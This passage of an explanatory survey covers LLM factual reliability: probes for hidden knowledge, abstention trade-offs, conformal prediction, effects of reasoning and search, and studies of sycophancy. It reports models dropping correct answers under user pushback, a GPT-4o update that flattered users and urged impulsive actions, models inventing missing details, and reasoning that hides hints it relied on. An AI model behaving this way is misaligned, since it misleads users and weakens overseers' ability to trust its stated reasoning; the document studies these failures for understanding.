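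Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy improved by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, mainly those where the model produced the right answer but no more often than other answers. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still usually generate a wrong one.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition. Take one question and all the pairs made up of a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The model's knowledge under a scoring method *S* is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

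$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(\text{right}) > S(\text{wrong})}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a higher *K* than any score based on its output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the correct one if the model hadn't produced it. A probe of the activations had a higher *K* than the best output score, with an average relative gain of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

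For example, Gemma's most likely answer to "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" was BMW. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
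| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Out of eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the probability of writing each answer ranks three correctly, the "True" check ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe still scored the correct answer above every wrong one once the researchers had added it. Some of these successes may be luck, because a random score would rank the correct answer above 20 wrong ones one time in 21. The probe was also trained on about 2,000 questions of the same four kinds, while the output scores used no training questions.

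Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples gave a small practical gain, raising accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but a system that could guarantee this would not need the probe.

Yona and colleagues doubt that better probes will solve the problem. They point out that probes trained on one task work poorly on others and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. They also cite an experiment in which training models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules did not teach them to admit inventing facts. A reliable truth signal would have to work across the whole range of obscure facts, and they see little evidence that one exists.

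The findings on hidden knowledge are compatible with this view, because they concern a different task. *K* measures whether a score can rank the candidate answers to one question. A user who has only one answer needs a score that can be compared across questions. In the Volvo example, the probe ranks the candidates perfectly but gives even the best one less than a 50% chance of being right, so a filter set at 50% would reject them all. The correct answer, "Volvo", scores only 0.015 higher than the wrong answer "BMW Group".

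### What limited discrimination costs

Yona and colleagues collected AUROC values for factual questions, mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Some of these values come from semantic entropy and other output signals. For example, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached between 0.68 and 0.72 on biographies. Orgad and colleagues' 0.85 on trivia is at the top of the range, and their higher values come from pronoun and mathematics tasks.

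Yona and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many right answers are lost when a model withholds doubtful ones. They generated 25,000 artificial answers and drew confidence scores from two overlapping distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining loss came from poor discrimination between right and wrong answers. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. The loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or above.

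The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines, so it understates the error rate among the answers a user sees. After withholding 52% of its right answers, the simulated model answers 36% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, so about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. Under the same distributions, the model would have to withhold roughly 97% of its right answers to bring that 12% down to 5%.

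Results from a real model suggest a similar trade-off. In the SimpleQA test by Kalai and colleagues, letting GPT-5-mini decline to answer, rather than telling it to guess, removed almost three quarters of its errors and about a quarter of its right answers. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, these results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.8.

AUROC doesn't determine exactly how many right answers a model must withhold to reduce its errors, because it averages over all possible thresholds, and two signals with the same AUROC can give different results at the threshold a developer uses. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve of right answers kept against errors remaining. In their plot of results on another set of short factual questions, no model combined high accuracy with few errors. Gemini 4 Carbon has since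 come closer to that combination on AA-Omniscience, but its scores there don't show how many right answers it withheld.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A developer who withholds doubtful answers has to choose a confidence threshold. Conformal prediction sets this threshold with a statistical guarantee, even if the confidence score is poorly calibrated. It usually returns a set of answers that contains a right one with a probability the developer chooses.

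Suppose the score is the share of sampled answers that agree, and a developer has nine test questions with known answers. For each question, the developer records 1 minus the score of the right answer, so a large number means that the model gave the right answer little support. If no sample is right, the number is infinite. Sorted, the nine numbers are

0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80.

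The method adds infinity as a tenth number to stand for the new question. For an 80% guarantee, the threshold is the eighth smallest of the ten, which is 0.60. For each new question, the system returns every answer that at least 40% of the samples give. If 55% of the samples give one answer, 42% another and 3% a third, it returns the first two.

The guarantee follows from a simple symmetry. If the new question is like the nine test questions, its number is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, so it falls within the first eight at least 80% of the time. In general, for a chosen risk α,

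$$P(\text{the set contains a right answer}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This argument requires no assumption about how the model works, but it does require the test questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. A guarantee based on medical test questions therefore doesn't extend to legal questions.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over questions, so the sets may contain a right answer 95% of the time for easy topics and 50% for hard ones. An 80% guarantee also doesn't necessarily mean that single-answer sets are right 80% of the time, because it covers sets of all sizes together.

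The method also can't return an answer that the model never produces. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lowest achievable risk is roughly the share of test questions for which no sample is right. For Gekhman and colleagues' questions, that share was 56% even with 1,000 samples, so no threshold could guarantee a right answer more than about 44% of the time.

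A better confidence score doesn't change the guarantee, but it makes the sets smaller and therefore more useful. Wang, Kuang and colleagues tried to improve the score with information from inside the model. For each layer they measured how much less surprising a sampled answer becomes when the model has the question in front of it:

$$I_\ell = H_\ell(y \mid \text{no question}) - H_\ell(y \mid \text{question})$$

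Here *H* is the average negative log probability of the tokens in answer *y*, computed from layer ℓ. They summed *H* over the layers, rescaled the result, and averaged it with the share of samples that gave the answer. In tests on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they report that this score balanced small sets against few misses better than scores based on output alone. The gain was clearest when they set the threshold on questions from one academic discipline and tested it on another.

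However, they don't claim that the new score restores the guarantee when the questions change. This limits the use of conformal prediction in a general chatbot, whose users may ask about anything. The guarantee is more credible for a narrower service, such as one that answers questions about a single company's insurance policies, but the developer would still have to set the threshold again whenever the questions change.

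## Does reasoning or searching first make answers more reliable?

A filter can only select from the answers a model produces. Reasoning or searching before replying can lead a model to correct answers it would not have given directly, but it can also introduce new errors and change the model's confidence.

### What writing out the steps changes

A model computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of work per token. If a user asks for only the result of 47 × 36, the model has to do most of the multiplication before it writes the first digit. If it can write out the steps first, it can produce 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, and finally their sum, 1,692, with each line becoming part of the input for the next.

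The probability of an answer *a* to a question *x* is then an average over every piece of reasoning *r* that the model might write:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r)$$

Reasoning first makes answers more accurate if the model's reasoning usually leads to the right answer. But a mistake in an early step can make every later step wrong. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right only about 82% of the time, unless the model corrects its mistakes.

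The gain in accuracy can still be large, as it was in Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off.

Letter counting, as in the "DEEPSEEK" example, improves for a different reason. A model has usually learned how each of its tokens is spelled, and writing the letters one by one puts each letter in its own token, which makes them easier to count.

### When reasoning helps a model recall a fact

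Reasoning first helps a model answer questions about isolated facts, such as a person's birthday, even though the birthday can't be worked out from the name. It helps mostly with facts the model has already stored.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to fill in the missing name or date without reasoning. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third without reasoning. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

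Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for facts from rarely visited pages and by 11 points for facts from popular ones. For GPT-5, it narrowed the gap between ordinary and reversed questions from 9 points to 2, so it also partly remedies the reversal curse.

These models haven't stored 95% of all facts, though. Wikipedia is unusually prominent in training data, and the passage may also help a model guess. If the training text never mentions a private person's birthday, reasoning can still only produce a guess.

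Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps with simple facts. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 20.6% of the questions in a corrected version of SimpleQA. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2%. The filler contained no information, so the extra tokens apparently give the model more room to compute. The benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler, then shrank.

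The content of the reasoning helped too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong man, but it got the answer right after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts from the model's reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and supplied the remaining facts to the model with its reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length.

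The model can also invent these related facts. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 pieces of reasoning per question and had a model with web search check the facts in them. When all the facts were correct, 41.4% of the final answers were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was false. Hard questions probably cause both kinds of error, so the researchers also compared reasoning about the same question. They fitted a line relating accuracy with false facts to accuracy without them, and its slope was 0.84, where 1 would mean no difference. Chance variation in the estimates would pull the slope somewhat below 1 even if false facts did no harm, so the evidence that they cause wrong answers is suggestive but not strong.

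Reasoning models don't always reason as well as they could when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its scores on two sets of factual questions by 1.1 and 1.3 points. The same instruction did not help with mathematics, the kind of task developers usually use to train reasoning.

### More answers and more errors

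OpenAI (2025) compared its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with the earlier o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The comparison appeared in the April system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report on the models' safety and behaviour.

| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, hallucinated | PersonQA, right | PersonQA, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 47% | 16% |
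| o3 | 49% | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 36% | 48% |

On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1. Both are reasoning models, so this comparison can't show that reasoning causes hallucination. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and called for more research into the cause. If the reported accuracy and hallucination rates are shares of all questions, o3 answered 92 of every 100 questions and o1 answered 63, so o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less.

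A better test compares reasoning models with the models they were trained from. Yao, Liu and colleagues did this for three ways of training a model to reason in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025). The table gives accuracy before and after this training for some of their models.

| Training in reasoning | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example solutions, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
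| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Example solutions only | Llama-3.1-8B → DeepSeek's distilled version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Example solutions only | Qwen3-14B, base → reasoning version | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models that had both kinds of training became more accurate, while most of the others became less accurate. Yao and colleagues conclude that incomplete training increases hallucination, but they measured only accuracy here, which would also fall if a model declined more questions. Companies generally use both kinds of training for their main reasoning models, so the worst results in the table come from models that few people use.

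The evidence on abstention is clearer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some lack essential information. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models, s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also did worse on mathematics and science questions with missing information, often making up the missing details. With more reasoning tokens, s1.1 became more accurate, but its abstention rate on unanswerable questions stayed flat or fell. The results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of effort were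 mixed.

*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that do not exist, gives mixed results. Reasoning models hallucinated more than other models overall. They were more likely to abstain when asked directly whether the thing existed, but failed much more often on other questions, such as what a term meant or when something happened. More reasoning did not increase hallucination. GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort, though at medium and high effort it often reached the length limit before it finished.

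*HalluWorld* (2026) compares models' statements with a synthetic world whose facts the researchers control. Reasoning made little difference overall to how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hallucinated. GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% of cases with reasoning off and 4.8–5.0% with it on, while Claude hallucinated in 7.2% with it off and 7.7–8.1% with it on. Most of Claude's increase came from questions about cause and effect, where its rate rose from 19.7% with reasoning off to 27.1% at the highest reasoning setting.

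A reasoning model can decline to answer instead of guessing. GPT-5-mini, for example, declined most of the plain SimpleQA questions in the test by Kalai and colleagues.

### Training that rewards finishing

The usual explanation for this reluctance to abstain is that rewarding only correct results encourages guessing. The training problems also normally have an answer, so the model isn't rewarded for recognising that a question lacks information. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this makes models favour definite answers. Yona and colleagues similarly argue that such training encourages models to complete a line of reasoning rather than abstain, even if they end up justifying a wrong answer.

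The most direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a version of the model after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then got worse after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward can't be the only cause, since abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The example conversations may have included too few such questions. The two reasoning models in the main comparison had also learned from solutions written by stronger models, whose habit of answering instead of abstaining they may have picked up.

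Kirichenko and colleagues found that models express more uncertainty in their reasoning than in their final replies. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but still fail to abstain. If so, part of the problem is how models respond to doubt, which should be easier to change than what they know. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention with a system prompt, an instruction that a developer places before the conversation, without causing many needless refusals, but they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

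### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A developer could use a model's confidence to help decide how much computing to give a question before the model reasons, which attempts to abandon while it reasons, and which finished solution to choose afterwards. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, July 2026) tested all three uses on versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Three versions of a model were trained on the same mathematics problems. The supervised version imitated correct solutions written by a stronger model. The reinforcement learning version earned rewards for correct results. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the probabilities that the stronger model gives to each token.

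Li and colleagues measured confidence at each token from the *k* most likely next tokens:

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in \text{top } k} \log p(v)$$

The score rises as more of the probability goes to one token. With two tokens, an even split gives 0.69 and a 99/1 split gives 2.31. The score isn't an estimated probability of being right, so the results below concern discrimination, although Li and colleagues call it calibration. The figures are averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

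| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy of a majority vote | Accuracy of a vote among the most confident 10% of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The distilled model's confidence before reasoning was the best guide to which problems it would solve, though not a strong one. Li and colleagues call the reinforcement learning model's early confidence unreliable, but its AUROC was below 0.5 on all four sets, so it was usually more confident about problems it went on to fail than about those it solved. Reversing the signal would give an AUROC of 0.68, the highest of the four, but a developer who took it at face value would send the hard problems to the setting that uses the least compute.

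On the hardest competition problems, the supervised model's confidence during reasoning best distinguished right solutions from wrong ones. When Li and colleagues stopped low-confidence attempts early and cut the number of tokens to 30%, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 18.8% to 26.9%. In the reinforcement learning model, right and wrong solutions had almost the same confidence at first, but their confidence diverged later. In the distilled model, wrong solutions ended with higher confidence than right ones.

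After reasoning, choosing the most confident solutions meaningfully helped only the reinforcement learning model. This seems to conflict with Althoubi's finding that weighting votes by confidence was not reliably better than a plain vote. Much of the improvement came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is three or four problems. The study does show that a signal can be useful at one stage and misleading at another, but one small model tested only on mathematics is too little to generalise from.

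### Do reasoning models express their confidence better?

Reasoning seems to make a model's stated confidence better calibrated. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their ordinary counterparts in every set-up, even when the ordinary models had more elaborate prompts. However, some of the reasoning models rarely considered their own confidence, so the researchers forced them to, which users don't normally do. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) advises developers to let a model reason enough before they trust the confidence it reports.

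When a model reasons before answering, the probability it gives to its chosen option tends to become a worse guide to whether that option is correct. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models became more confident when they reasoned first, especially when they were wrong. On subjects such as history, which need little reasoning, accuracy barely changed and often fell. Yaldiz and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3 models were nearly certain of their answers after reasoning.

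*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that particular expressions in a model's reasoning tend to make it overconfident. Words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which developers sometimes insert to prolong reasoning, also contribute to confidence.

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, asked whether the doubt a model expresses in its reasoning matches its internal uncertainty. They had another model rate, from 0 to 1, how decisive each step sounded, and compared the ratings with several measures of internal confidence. They tested two small models before and after fine-tuning on long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

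On graduate-level science questions, fine-tuning lowered the decisiveness of the Llama model's wording from 0.80 to 0.46. But its internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89 on a measure based on activations and from 0.74 to 0.79 on one based on token probabilities. The Qwen model's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its token-based confidence fell only from 0.91 to 0.82, so at most a small part of its more cautious wording reflected lower confidence. Prompts that had made ordinary models' wording more faithful to their confidence had almost no effect on reasoning models.

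A decisive tone is also a poor guide to accuracy. A distilled DeepSeek model answered 6% of very hard expert questions correctly, with an average decisiveness of 0.68. On competition mathematics, it answered 63% correctly, with a decisiveness of 0.83.

The positive results about stated confidence are compatible with the negative results about wording, because a model can give a reasonable percentage after pages of uninformative hesitation. Measures of internal confidence also disagree. Gani and colleagues found that decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with token-based confidence but only 0.10 with agreement between repeated samples.

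### Is the written reasoning a reliable account?

Users can often see some of an assistant's reasoning and may treat it as evidence for the answer. This can be justified in mathematics, where a reader can check each step and a valid proof is valid however the model found it. It is harder to justify when the reader can't check the steps and trusts that the text shows how the model reached its answer.

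The filler experiment shows that the words of the reasoning don't contain all of the useful computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 26.2% of the time with meaningless filler and, in a related test, 27.9% of the time with its own reasoning, so filler provided most of the benefit for a single attempt. Its own reasoning had a clearer advantage when the model could make many attempts.

In one example from Gekhman and colleagues, a model's reasoning could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the model had looked up the answer. They asked in which year Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning. The reasoning only restated the question and included a plan to search the web, but the model had no access to search. Filler of similar length also produced the right answer.

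Reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions and found that models that used a hint often didn't mention it in their reasoning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists this gap between internal computation and written reasoning among the side effects of reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues describe a more visible failure, in which a model's final answer doesn't match the reasoning above it.

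Errors in the reasoning are a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. On a set of simple questions about people, companies and other entities, Gemini's answers were right 71% of the time when the facts in its reasoning were correct and 32% when at least one was false. Correct facts are less reassuring, because on the SimpleQA questions most answers were not right even when every fact in the reasoning was correct. Readers may not look for errors, and Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that reasoning models' falsehoods are harder to spot because the surrounding text is orderly and persuasive.

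### What search adds

Search can supply facts the model never stored, including facts about events after its training ended. It can also give users a source to check, so they don't have to rely on the model alone.

Models with search can be good at checking simple facts. Gekhman and colleagues used one to check Gemini's reasoning, and when people reviewed a small sample of the checks, the model was right nearly every time it reached a verdict. It could decline to give one, which made the task easier. Calderon and colleagues used a similar automatic process to build their questions, and discarded fewer than 2% of the facts after a manual check. Those facts came from Wikipedia, so a search engine could find them easily, whereas obscure or disputed claims are harder to check.

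A model can't answer some questions no matter how much it searches. For example, it can find the usual dose of prednisone for dogs, but not the weight of the user's dog.

A model also has to decide when to search. Searching for everything is slow and expensive, and Yona and colleagues report that current search agents overuse their tools. They argue that a model needs a good estimate of its own uncertainty to decide well. The experiment by Xie and colleagues supports this, since their supervised model got nearly all of the benefit of searching by looking up only some of the questions. But a model that is wrongly certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia would not look it up.

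The same problem arises when a source contradicts what the model has stored. Suppose the model's memory is right 70% of the time on a kind of question, a web page is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If they disagree, and the two never make the same mistake, the probabilities are

$$\text{page right: } \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.37} = 73\%, \qquad \text{memory right: } \frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.37} = 19\%$$

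The page and the model's memory disagree 37% of the time, and in 8% of those disagreements both are wrong. If the model's memory were right 95% of the time, the page would be right in 31% of disagreements and the memory in 66%, so the model should keep its own answer. An overconfident model whose memory is right 70% of the time but who treats it as 95% reliable would reject the page in every disagreement and be right in only 19% of them. A model that always believed the page would avoid this error, but it would also repeat whatever a bad page said.

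A citation is useful only if the cited page supports the claim, and a user can't tell whether it does from the link alone. If 95% of an assistant's citations support their claims and the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 citations in an answer support their claims is only 36%. A page can also support the claim and be wrong, and several pages may repeat the same original mistake. If the model settled on its answer before looking for a page to cite, the user can't learn from the link how the model reached that answer. The user can still read the page, which is better evidence than the model's reasoning.

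## Why do models give up correct answers when users push back?

When a user expresses doubt about a correct answer, the model may abandon it. Researchers count this as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is usually trying to check the answer, but learns almost nothing from the reply if the model changes right answers about as readily as wrong ones.

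Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran an early test of how assistants respond to pushback. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, factual and mathematical questions and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often apologised for correct answers and sometimes replaced them with wrong ones, even when they had stated high confidence. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then switched to India after the objection.

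### What preference data reward

RLHF trains assistants on people's choices between answers. Sharma and colleagues looked for sycophancy in 15,000 such choices collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. Training on these choices therefore rewards both agreement and truthfulness, which conflict when the user is wrong.

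To test that conflict, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then compared replies that convincingly agreed with replies that corrected the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the agreeing reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred the agreeing reply 45% of the time. These are close to worst cases, because the researchers chose each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts by its score on a similar reward model.

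As the misconceptions got harder, crowdworkers also became less reliable at choosing the reply that corrected the misconception and explained why. They were judging replies to somebody else, so flattery can't fully explain their mistakes. They had no internet access, and a rater who can't check the facts has to go by how convincing a reply sounds.

### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when a model trains on such a reward. They use the formula from the section on post-training, in which training multiplies a reply's old probability by *e* to the power of its reward divided by β. Suppose raters choose an agreeing reply over a correction 55% of the time. The standard reward model then scores the agreeing reply higher by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement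 by about 7.4, so a model that endorsed the user's false belief in 20% of its replies before training would do so in 65% afterward. If raters had preferred the correction 55% of the time, the same training would have cut the rate to 3%.

For weak training (a large β), the change in the probability *p* of agreeing is approximately

$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\bigl(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\bigr)$$

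where the last two terms are the average rewards of agreeing and correcting replies. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero for a model that almost never endorses the false belief, so firm knowledge gives some protection. In the example above, a model that agreed 1% of the time would rise only to 7%.

Even if most raters prefer agreement, the reward may not favour it, because the reward model averages log-odds across comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time in each of nine comparisons, but only 5% of the time in a tenth, where that reply is plainly absurd. The average log-odds then favour correction.

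Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor agreement on factual questions in which the user states a wrong belief. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with the reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on 30–40% of the questions. When they sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sampling more replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. In their tests, training with Claude 2's reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy, while using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies reduced others.

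Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because that person holds the misconceptions expressed in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but chatbot companies collect ratings from their own users in this way.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial when considered alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The post gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

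OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users' reactions were positive, although user approval had also helped bias the training. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat it as a reason to block one.

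### Deference before an answer, capitulation after it

Preference training doesn't explain all sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants. It used multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly.

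In the first set-up, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. Yao and colleagues measured the model's lead with and without the claim. The lead is the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the model's own answer and the suggested one, and the push is how much the claim reduces the lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead without the claim.

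Suppose one model assigns 80% to its own answer and 10% to the one the user suggests, a lead of 2.08 in natural log probability, while another assigns 50% and 30%, a lead of 0.51. If the user's claim reduces both leads by 1, only the second model changes its answer. Counting changed answers would make the first model look more resistant to users when it was only more confident. Post-training often sharpens probabilities, so this count can hide how post-training affects sycophancy.

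Every base model deferred to such claims, and all of them gave more weight to a professor than to somebody described as usually wrong. This is unsurprising, since the models were trained to predict text, in which experts are more often right. In the second set-up, the user objected after the model had answered, without naming an alternative. Base models largely kept their answers, but every post-trained version dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, however confident it had been in them.

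Other researchers disagree about base models. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when merely challenged. Base models aren't built for conversation, so the result may depend on how the researchers presented the conversation to them.

### How often models give way

Yao and colleagues report that models in earlier studies dropped 10–80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording of the user's objection. The rate also depends on how sycophancy is defined. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of medical and mathematical questions that counted 58.2% of cases as sycophantic, though models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

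Persistent argument makes models give up correct answers more often than a single objection does. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) found in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* that GPT-4o, then a leading model, answered only 27% of a set of hard multiple-choice questions correctly after sustained misleading persuasion.

Newer models still accept wrong answers, and skill at a task doesn't reliably protect them. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability exercises together with wrong solutions that another model had written. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at the exercises without these solutions but were highly vulnerable to them, while Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant.

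Rankings also change with the task. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) tested whether chatbots would accept false claims about films and novels. According to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, models usually say correctly that *Good Will Hunting* has no scene that refers to Hitler, but many invent one after a nudge from the user. One of the researchers wrote in Stuff (2026) that Claude was the most resistant, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind.

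### Repeating a falsehood

A user can change a model's answer without arguing. Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues at the University of Arizona studied the effect of repetition in a 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports*. Financial Express reports that they wrote 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and presented them to seven models, repeating some up to 50 times in one conversation. The share of false statements the models affirmed ranged from about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5. If these are shares of all replies, and the researchers repeated every statement 50 times, Claude affirmed a false statement in about 4 of 5,000 replies.

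GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first, but after 50 repetitions it accepted 18. In 34 of 100 conversations it rejected a claim, accepted it and then rejected it again. Kelley's *Study*, the university's announcement, adds that all seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics. This fits the account by Yao and colleagues, since it takes less pressure to change an answer that has only a small lead over the alternatives.

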